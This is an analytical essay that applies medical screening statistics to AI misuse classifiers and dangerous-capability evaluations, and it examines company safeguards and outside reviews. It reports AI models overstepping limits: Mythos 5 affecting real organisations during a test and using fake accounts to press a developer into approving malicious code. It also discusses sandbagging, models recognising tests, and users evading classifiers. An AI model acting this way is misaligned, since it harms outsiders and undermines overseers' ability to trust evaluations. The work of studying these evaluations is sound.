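Unlike a tumour, a person who wants dangerous help from a model can learn from a refusal and try again. They can also use a second account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, or switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring its use.

The accuracy of a misuse classifier can therefore decline even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose that of the imaginary service's 100 dangerous exchanges a day, 80 come from careless people and 20 from careful ones. The classifier catches 95% of the careless exchanges and 70% of the careful ones, or 76 plus 14, for the usual total of 90. Then people learn that the service screens its users, and 60 of the careless exchanges stop. The classifier now catches 19 careless exchanges and 14 careful ones, 33 out of 40, so its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to about 83%. If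 the careful users also get better at evading the classifier, so that it catches only 30% of their exchanges, its sensitivity falls to about 63%.

A company that keeps testing its classifier on last year's attacks would miss all of this and go on measuring 90%. Bacteria also evolve resistance to antibiotics, so laboratories keep testing fresh samples. A misuse classifier likewise needs to be tested on fresh samples, both from real traffic and from new attempts to break it.

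Harmless users have no reason to leave or to change how they write, so the false flags stay at about 50,000 a day. Once the 60 careless exchanges disappear, the number of false flags for every true one rises from 556 to about 1,500, so a flagged user is more likely to be innocent than before. A rule that bans an account after a set number of flags may have been reasonable in the first year but too harsh by the third, and staff who learned early on to be suspicious of flagged users ought to become less so.

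#### Deterrence and displacement

The 60 missing exchanges may be the programme's greatest success or worth nothing, depending on where the people who sent them went. In the earlier example, a dangerous exchange had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 million loss, so preventing one entirely saves $5,000 on average. If the sender gets weaker help elsewhere, the saving is 40% of that, or $2,000, the same as for a refusal.

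| What the missing users did | Saving from the 60 missing exchanges | Net benefit of screening a day |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up | $300,000 | $316,000 |
| Used weaker help elsewhere | $120,000 | $136,000 |
| Used an equally good model that nobody screens | $0 | −$50,000 |

The first two rows also include $66,000 from the 33 exchanges the classifier still catches, and every row subtracts $50,000 for wrong blocks. In the last row refusals are worthless too, because anyone refused can use the other model. The company's records are the same in all three cases, with 33 true flags and 50,000 false ones. Screening would seem to be worth $16,000 a day based on those flags alone, down from $130,000 before the 60 left.

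A fall in true flags may mean that screening deterred people, that it moved them elsewhere, or that they are still there and the classifier no longer catches them. Displacement can make matters worse, because a company can ban a user or warn the police about one, but nobody is in a position to notice someone who runs an open-weight model at home. But running a large model takes money and skill, and some people who wanted an easy answer will lose interest.

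Deterrence also affects people who have nothing to hide. Cheon and colleagues cite studies which found that, after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance in 2013, fewer people read Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects, and searches declined for terms that users thought might attract the government's attention. Nearly all of these people must have been harmless. An evaluation that counts deterred attackers as a benefit of screening should also count the students and patients who stop asking questions for the same reason.

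### Fable 5's undisclosed safeguard

If attackers learn from refusals, a company has a reason to hide the refusals from them. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with a safeguard in Fable 5 against requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building their training systems or designing specialised chips. According to the original text, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, this safeguard "will not be visible to the user". The model would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, for instance by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

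Anthropic had two kinds of reason, the first of which concerned the restriction itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, mentions a worry about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though Anthropic is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical block also stops those who would ignore the terms.

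Anthropic gave the second reason, for hiding the restriction, only when it apologized. In a statement that Willison reproduces, it explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one "can be targeted more narrowly", which let the company launch quickly "with very few false positives". This is a serious argument, because if attackers can see each refusal, the company needs a wide safety margin that also catches harmless users, and secrecy would have spared most of them.

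The announcement was one paragraph in a 319-page document, and people reacted within hours. According to Goldman, the researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the move strengthened the case that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would sabotage a use of the model for others while keeping it for itself. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* also reports a worry that the limits would obstruct academic research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more sympathetic in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction and that its serious mistake was to hide it.

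Mowshowitz's distinction seems right, because hiding the safeguard made each error much worse. Someone who gets a refusal loses a few minutes and goes elsewhere, but someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks, or publish a test of the model that is wrong for reasons nobody outside Anthropic could discover. If secrecy cuts the number of wrong flags to a tenth but makes each one a hundred times as harmful, the total harm to users is ten times greater. Nobody could check the claim of very few false positives either, since people don't complain about flags they don't know about. The 0.03% is a flag rate, and on the imaginary service it would mean 30,000 exchanges a day for which users had no redress.

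The secrecy is harder to defend because the restriction protects Anthropic from competitors as well as protecting the world from careless developers. A heading elsewhere in the system card refers to "our competitive use safeguards". People would blame a hospital that secretly gave some patients a weaker drug, whatever its reasons, and would blame it more if those patients worked for a rival hospital.

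Within a day or so of the launch, Anthropic reversed the policy and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It now openly sends flagged requests to an Opus model and gives software developers a reason for each block. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives under the new policy while the company refined the classifiers, as one would expect from its own argument for secrecy.

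Some secrecy about screening is easier to justify than this. Airports tell passengers what they may not carry and stop them openly when an alarm goes off, but they don't publish the scanner's settings. Similarly, Cheon and colleagues say that companies that report users to the police should disclose the facts that lead to a referral but not the detection algorithm, and may delay telling the user until the danger has passed. Under the same approach to refusals, a company would tell users which subjects it blocks and when it has blocked their requests, but keep the classifier's details private. Anthropic had disclosed the subject, though only in a very long document. It had not told users when they were blocked, which they needed to know to protect themselves.

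### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, which it says is meant to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Customers normally pay nothing when a classifier blocks a request before the model has produced any output, but they do pay if the block comes from the classifiers for biology, the development of advanced language models, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). If the request then goes to an Opus model, the customer also pays for that answer, minus a credit for some of the repeated processing.

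Suppose a service charges 5 cents for each blocked request. The people who attacked Anthropic's weapons classifiers for prize money made about 198,000 attempts, which would have cost them a total of $9,900 if every attempt had been blocked. That might deter a hobbyist but probably not a government. On the imaginary service, the senders of dangerous requests would pay $4.50 a day between them, and everyone else would pay $2,500. A real service may have many more attackers who send blocked requests in bulk, and they would then pay a larger share.

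As of September 2026, Anthropic says it charges for blocked questions only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest, but it doesn't publish the rates. Those rates may also leave out many of the people it charges. A virologist whose legitimate question falls in an area that Anthropic blocks on purpose might not count as a false positive, but is still charged even though Fable 5 didn't answer.

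Medical screening programmes don't usually charge healthy patients for false alarms, and an AI company could avoid charging harmless users for wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic already invites users to report wrong blocks. If it refunded the charge whenever a reviewer agreed that a block was wrong, harmless users would have a reason to report errors the company needs to know about, and attackers would still pay for their attempts.

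## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Before a company decides how strictly to screen its users, it has to test how dangerous its model is. It has few models to test, so it can re-examine one that it flagged by mistake. Dangerous abilities are also no longer rare among frontier models, the most capable of their time. The main worry is therefore a false clearance, in which a dangerous model passes the test and is released without the safeguards it needs.

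### The arithmetic of false clearance

Suppose half of all new frontier models are dangerous, and a test for danger has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. For 200 models, the results would be:

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Cleared | 30 | 95 | 125 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

About 93% of the flags are right, so false alarms are a minor problem. But 30 of the 125 cleared models are dangerous, or 24%. With the same symbols as before, the share of cleared models that are dangerous is

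π × (1 − Se) / [π × (1 − Se) + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR)].

The same test gives very different results at other base rates.

| Models that are dangerous | Flagged models that are harmless | Cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 39% | 3% |
| 50% | 7% | 24% |
| 80% | 2% | 56% |

Reducing false positives made flags on exchanges more reliable because misuse is rare, but making clearances of models more reliable depends on raising sensitivity. If half of models are dangerous, raising sensitivity to 90% would lower the share of dangerous models among those cleared from 24% to under 10%. Raising specificity to 100% instead would lower it only to 23%.

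These error rates are invented because nobody knows the real ones. To measure sensitivity, researchers would need a set of models that everyone agrees are dangerous. Models, like requests, also vary in how dangerous they are.

New models also tend to resemble their predecessors. If a company is 95% sure before testing that a more capable successor to a dangerous model is dangerous too, it should still be about 86% sure after this test clears the new model. Comparison works better when the model already assessed is the more capable one. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This shortcut is sensible, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

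### One biology evaluation, from threat to decision

Anthropic's safety framework distinguishes two threats from chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first (CB-1) is a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and use them. The second (CB-2) concerns novel weapons.

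Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, because the model could save even experts substantial time and was good at combining knowledge from different fields. The company responded with real-time classifiers, controls on who could be exempt from them, rewards for finding ways around them, and security against theft of the model.

By the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was also worried about well-resourced groups doing highly risky biological research, which is closer to the second threat. In one test described in its launch announcement, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type of virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. The test used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Anthropic's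 Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic hadn't trained them for this task.

The specialised models are a good comparison because they are among the tools an attacker might otherwise use. The result falls far short of showing that a model could help someone design a weapon. Anthropic points out that shell assembly is the easiest trait to predict in such a virus.

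No score on this test counts as a positive result. Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed the threshold using everything it knows, and it has since changed that threshold. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the threshold for novel weapons now concerns whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. In the August 2026 report that introduced the change, Anthropic stopped short of saying that its models could do this, according to Webull, an investment site. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low but very uncertain.

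A company can have good reasons to move a cut-off, such as a clearer idea of what attackers lack. But when it changes the cut-off and reports a result below the new one in the same document, readers can't tell whether the model would have passed under the old one. Anthropic could solve this by giving its verdict under both cut-offs.

Anthropic blocked most biology on Fable 5 without waiting for this threshold to be met, because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough. This resembles starting treatment because a disease can't be ruled out.

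### Whether the results predict harm

Doctors validate a test for heart risk by following patients for years and counting heart attacks. No comparable study has shown that models that show more dangerous capability in tests go on to cause more harm. The human uplift trials come closest, but their participants are volunteers doing assigned tasks.

Anthropic's cases of observed misuse do not provide the missing follow-up. They involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic reports that none involved Fable or Mythos models except for one case of distillation. The models that tested as most dangerous therefore appear to have done the least harm, but they also had the strictest safeguards or the fewest users, and Fable 5 came out only in June, when more than half of the period had passed. If the safeguards worked, there would be little harm to observe even if the tests were right. Anthropic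 may also have missed some cases.

A lack of incidents over a short period is also weak evidence, because rare disasters would probably not have happened yet. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with the company partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence against frequent incidents. But if disasters struck at random once every two months on average, the first month would still pass without one about 60% of the time, and the disasters that matter here should be far rarer than that.

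Testing a model for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

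This exercise didn't meet the British requirement for a safe test. AISI no longer allows internet access by default, which protects outsiders. But testers may now learn less about what a model can do with the internet, and a model may more easily recognise a sealed network as a test.

### How tests miss capabilities

A test that is too easy can't show that a model is safe. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, though it occasionally misread complicated instructions. METR couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. It still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that take several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier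 models.

Weak prompts or tools can also make a model look less capable than it is. For example, Anthropic had two models play *Slay the Spire*, a card game, with and without files for notes. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. If Anthropic had tested the models only without notes, it would have underestimated Fable 5 more than Opus 4.8. A company that keeps the same test set-up for each new model could therefore miss more capability each time, even if the set-up was adequate at first.

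Testers also have less time than attackers. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release and ran only a few tests of its own. It based its assessment mainly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Determined attackers can spend months finding out what a model will do, and they have no reason to publish what they learn.

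Capabilities can also grow after the test. A developer may connect the model to better software, or somebody may train an open-weight model further. Doctors call a tumour that shows up between two rounds of screening an interval cancer. The last test may have missed it, or it may have grown since. The same two explanations are possible when a cleared model turns out to be dangerous. The first calls for a better test, and the second for more frequent testing.

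#### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, whereas a patient can't lower their blood pressure by knowing that it is being measured. Recognising the test is mainly a problem in tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will attack a real company. In a test of ability, it matters if the model then does worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

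In the AISI exercise, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but if the models behaved better because they were more aware of the test, the good results may mean very little.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. But it acknowledges, as limitations of its assessment, that the models may have such capabilities and may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

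Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance by reading the model's written reasoning. METR used an AI reviewer to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading.

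This works only if the model writes down what it is doing. If training rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, a model may learn to leave out whatever graders mark down. One of the problems Mowshowitz lists in Anthropic's August report is that models' reasoning was exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot".

### A statistical check for underperformance

Exam boards have long had a way to spot suspicious answers without knowing what a candidate was thinking. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to language models. In item response theory, every test-taker has an ability θ, and every question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

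1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A student who gets hard questions right and easy ones wrong has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if the total score is ordinary. The pattern may be a sign of cheating or carelessness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated these values from up to 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks. They then told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question, only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a certain phrase appeared. The team wasn't told which runs had the extra instructions, and it set the cut-off so that the check wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models.

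| When the model changed its behaviour | Share caught from the pattern of answers |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 90% |
| Only when the phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every question | 35% |

The check mostly missed models that changed their behaviour everywhere, because such a model looks like an ordinary model with a different ability. A second check compared the ability estimated from 40 questions with an earlier estimate for the same model. It caught 84% of these models, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all three kinds.

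A false positive rate of 10% would be far too high for exchanges, since it would produce 10 million false flags a day on the imaginary service. For a company that tests 20 models a year, it means about two unnecessary re-examinations a year. Re-examining a model when either check flags it would probably add some more. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise treat the rate as a policy choice about how many honest models to re-examine.

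The value of a clear result depends heavily on the second check. Suppose one model in ten underperforms on every question. Passing the first check lowers the chance that a model is one of these only from 10% to about 7%, while passing both lowers it to under 1%. But a new model has no earlier estimate of its ability. Testers could compare it with its predecessor, but they would expect the new model to be better, so it could hide part of its improvement and still look normal.

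The study also didn't test for hidden skill. The benchmark mainly rewards refusals, so the models were pretending to be safer than they are, rather than less capable in biology. They were also instructed to pretend. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model that schemes on its own could be harder to catch, and that their experiments don't cover one trained to evade the checks. The method looks useful as a first test that takes few resources, but it can't yet establish that a model has no hidden ability to help with weapons.

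### How far outside reviewers trust the methods

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, completed a detailed outside review of the section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue aims its developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the safeguards or the models' training.

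They thought much less of the methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's approach would detect a higher risk if there were one. They were doubting its sensitivity, the measure of accuracy that matters most when dangerous models are common. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

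The two organisations' agreement relied on capabilities being limited, so a missed capability would undermine it. Yet in June, METR's own tasks had failed to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. The conclusion may still be right, because METR also has evidence from trends and other models, but it has less independent support than agreement between two organisations would suggest.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

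METR has also tracked a third kind of danger, that models might automate AI research so well that progress moves faster than safety work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Models had scored so well on most of the relevant tests that the results no longer distinguished between them, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who work with a model every day may judge it better than a benchmark can, but these employees weren't independent of Anthropic.

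By August, Anthropic had set its warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI sped it up, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company said its models hadn't reached this threshold, though it was less confident than before. METR, which had access to extensive unpublished data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic may therefore have cleared a model that should have triggered its own warning. Only a reviewer with unusual access could raise this possibility, and METR did so nearly four months after the date the assessment covered.

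### Repeat testing

Wilson and Jungner's tenth principle is that case-finding should be continuous. AI companies have mostly tested each model once, just before its public release. That timing suits dangers from public use, but it is too late for dangers from a company's own use of the model. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were already heavily using an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Mythos 5.

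METR (2026) thinks that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at release. Anthropic takes this approach in its risk reports, which come out every three to six months. Its rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE attributes the change to incidents in which Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. A single assessment at release would have left the first rating in place.

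Testing for dangerous capabilities on a fixed schedule is probably not enough, since a new tool can suddenly change what a model can do. It would make sense for a company to retest whenever it adds a major tool, raises a limit on how long the model can work, or learns of a much better way to prompt it. The company could also run new tests on older models it had already cleared. This would be the easiest way to find models that were wrongly cleared, and the results would give a rough estimate of the old tests' sensitivity.

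### What a positive result sets off

Before a company tests a model, it needs to know what it will do about a bad result. Its options range from adding classifiers to halting development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused parts of its work on Astra, then an upcoming model, after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the model had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A pause, unlike a refusal, can prevent harm from a model that has not yet reached customers.

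A plan also has to cover every place where people use the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure of this kind. Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers didn't run on chats with its contractors until April 2026. According to Webull, the company has fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but it acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere. An accurate capability test would not have prevented this failure, because Anthropic had acted on the test result but had not applied the classifiers everywhere.

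#### Safeguards without a diagnosis

Companies sometimes add safeguards when they haven't confirmed a danger but can't rule it out. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The high chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model is a good argument for the practice.

Let B be the good that safeguards do on a dangerous model, and K the harm they do on a harmless one, for instance by blocking biologists. In the example, 24% of cleared models are dangerous. Safeguards on a cleared model are then worthwhile on average if

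0.24 × B > 0.76 × K,

or if B is more than about 3.2 times K. If the danger is a pandemic, B could easily be that large. But then the company should put safeguards on every model, flagged or cleared, and the test makes no difference to the decision. With a sensitivity of 90%, B would have to be more than 9.5 times K, so there would be more cases in which a clear result justified lighter safeguards. A better test can therefore help biologists as well as the public.

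The calculation assumes one kind of danger and one set of safeguards, but companies can choose safeguards to fit the threat. WDBO reports that Anthropic judged that its 2025 models couldn't meaningfully help sophisticated users, so it made the models' safeguards less strict and aimed them mostly at novices. The precaution with Opus 4 concerned a different group of users, so it wasn't necessarily a false alarm.

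Precautions can also become permanent by default, because nobody can prove that a model is incapable of something. A company that takes precautions should say in advance what evidence would let it relax them, such as a large uplift trial in which the model gave no meaningful help.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

The British criteria require health services to carry out affordable primary prevention before they start screening. For a model, the closest equivalent is to remove hazardous material from its training text. If that works, the model has less dangerous capability to detect, and a classifier needs to block fewer requests.

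O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering of training data in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch on data with and without material related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it learns). The filter first searched for suspicious terms, and a small classifier could then examine the documents that contained them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

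The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove a classifier.

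The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. An attacker with a search tool or a folder of papers might therefore recover much of what the filter removed, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the filter with other defences.

A data filter is a screening test, with documents in place of users. It is easier to run in some ways, because documents don't change in response to the test and nobody is waiting for a result. But missed documents may do more damage as models learn more from fewer examples. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that tolerates such errors. During training, it steers what the model learns from labelled material into a separate set of parameters, which developers can later delete. When some labels were wrong, this removed biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia with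 less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the removed knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an older method that removes knowledge from a finished model.

Filtering seems less robust in models that read genetic sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of this kind, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black et al., 2025) describes training the model further on sequences from only 110 human viruses. Its predictions improved for viruses that were not in its training data, and it gained some ability to identify mutations that help the virus that causes COVID-19 evade immunity. That ability was weak, with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Still, the experiment shows that someone with a modest set of sequences can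 begin to undo the filtering.

It isn't clear how well any of this works for the largest models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were very small by current standards, and a frontier model may be able to work out some missing facts from general biology. Anthropic's models, for example, did well on the virus-shell test without any specific training for it. A developer could remove more biology from the training data to prevent this, but the same knowledge helps researchers design gene therapies.

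## Evidence that screening reduces harm, and who enforces the criteria

An accurate test with a sensible cut-off can still fail to make people safer, as the neuroblastoma programmes showed. The UK National Screening Committee therefore wants randomised trials of the whole programme, with illness or deaths as the outcome. Its *Evidence review criteria* (2013) allow an exception for certain high-risk groups, in which a trial may be impractical or unethical. Looser rules could allow too many targeted programmes, so the UK's four chief medical officers asked the committee to keep monitoring the exception's effects.

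A similar exception makes sense for AI safeguards against bioterrorism, because nobody could run a trial in which half of all would-be bioterrorists get help. But it should not excuse companies from testing how their safeguards affect scams or routine hacking, where trials are feasible.

### Why catching more cases proves little

Suppose 100 people a year develop a fast-growing cancer and another 100 develop a slow one. A scan can detect the fast cancer during the two years before symptoms begin, and the slow one during the eight years before. Everyone with the fast cancer dies of it exactly four years after symptoms begin, and nobody dies of the slow one. Treatment makes no difference to either.

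Without screening, doctors diagnose 200 people a year when symptoms appear. Five years later 100 of them are alive, so five-year survival is 50%.

Now a health service scans the whole population once. That day, 200 people have a detectable fast cancer (100 a year for two years) and 800 have a detectable slow one. Slow cancers are half of all new cases but 80% of those the scan finds, because they stay detectable for longer. This effect, called length bias, lifts five-year survival to at least 80%.

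The 200 people with fast cancers die when they would have died without the scan. But the scan found half of their cancers more than a year before symptoms, so those 100 people die more than five years after diagnosis and count as five-year survivors. This is lead-time bias. Five-year survival has risen from 50% to 90%, although the scan hasn't postponed any deaths.

A randomised trial avoids both biases by counting deaths among everyone offered the scan and everyone not offered it, whether or not doctors ever found a cancer. In this example the two groups would have the same death rate.

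AI companies mostly publish counts of accounts banned and networks disrupted, which are the equivalent of cancers found by screening. These counts measure the safeguards' activity, and length bias also distorts them. If romance scams that run for 60 days and intrusions that take three hours start equally often, a spot check of accounts will find 480 scams for every intrusion. A company could then report hundreds of successes while missing the fastest attackers.

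Early detection also does not prevent harm by itself. OpenAI's system flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account about eight months before the shooting, in which eight people died.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The most relevant recent trial in medicine is MASAI, which compared AI-supported and standard mammogram reading in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported reading and 52,872 had the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each scan.

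Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, sets out the main results.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was no worse than the standard method, and the results clearly showed this.

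The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because about two thirds of it comes from finding more cancers, whether or not they were dangerous. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding 6.4 cancers instead of 5.0 would have raised it from 74% to 78% even if the interval rate had stayed at 1.76. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, with only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next round, and some might never have caused harm.

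*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a more optimistic interpretation. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and the paper presents this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That may be right, but length bias would also produce many small tumours that haven't spread. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, so nobody knows how AI-supported reading affects either.

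AI companies could borrow the trial's basic design, because both groups of women were screened and only the method differed, but they would need faster results. The first women joined in April 2021, almost five years before the final results, whereas Anthropic went through three versions of Fable in about half a year. A trial of a misuse classifier needs outcomes that appear within weeks, or the system will be out of use by the time the results arrive.

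### Trials that AI companies could run

#### Randomised cut-offs

For misuse that does limited damage, such as small frauds, a company could apply a stricter cut-off to a random half of its accounts. It should randomise whole accounts rather than individual requests, because a user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request and try again. If it can tell that several accounts belong to one person, it should put them all in the same group.

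The main outcome would be the number of frauds that victims, banks or the police trace to an account. To measure the harm of screening in the same experiment, the company could also count the harmless users in each group who abandoned a task or cancelled a subscription.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 accounts under the looser cut-off takes part in a confirmed fraud, and the stricter one reduces this by 20%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of accounts needed in each group is roughly

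n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Here n is about 353,000, which a service with hundreds of millions of users could easily reach. Outcome data would be harder to get, because banks and police forces would have to tell the company which frauds they had confirmed.

This trial would miss displacement. If fraudsters in the strict group moved to a rival's model, their accounts would show no fraud, but their victims would lose just as much.

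#### Staggered introduction

A company could instead introduce a safeguard region by region, in random order, and compare regions that have it with those still waiting. Sánchez mentions a trial of this type at four stroke centres. Every region eventually gets the safeguard, so this design is easier to defend than one that leaves a group without it.

The outcome could be all reported fraud in a region, including fraud committed with other companies' models, which would capture both deterrence and displacement. But one company's safeguard might change a region's total by only a fraction of a percent, and with just a few dozen regions, an ordinary crime wave could easily hide a change that small. The design suits large changes, or safeguards that several companies introduce together.

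A randomized rollout would also work for loosening a filter. If a company unblocked professional virology for laboratories in random order, it could measure how much more research the early ones completed than those still blocked.

#### Shadow deployment

A shadow deployment, like the one Anthropic ran for its two-stage weapons classifier, can provide a flag rate and, if people check the flags, a positive predictive value, but it can't show whether blocking prevents harm.

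Because nobody blocks the flagged requests in this design, staff could also follow a random sample of flagged accounts and count how many went on to attempt fraud, which no other design allows. That would give an estimate of how often true cases lead to harm, the number this subject most lacks. The method works only for minor misuse, because the company would have to step in when it saw a serious threat.

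#### Audits of unflagged traffic

An audit like the one of Ash, the mental-health chatbot, can measure sensitivity, except for very rare misuse.

A company could also work backwards from known harms. Whenever the police or a victim linked a crime to an account, staff would check whether the classifier had ever flagged that account. Unflagged accounts would be the counterpart of interval cancers. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account may be an example, if it contained anything a classifier should have caught. A rise in the number of unflagged accounts would be a warning even if bans were rising too. The count would still miss crimes that nobody connects to a chatbot and crimes committed with models people run at home.

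### Why no trial can show fewer catastrophes

The same formula requires much larger trials when harms are very rare. If 1 in 100 million accounts would lead to a catastrophe and a filter prevents a fifth of these catastrophes, a trial needs about 35 billion accounts in each group, more than four times the number of people alive. No company should begin such a trial, and none would continue it after the first catastrophe.

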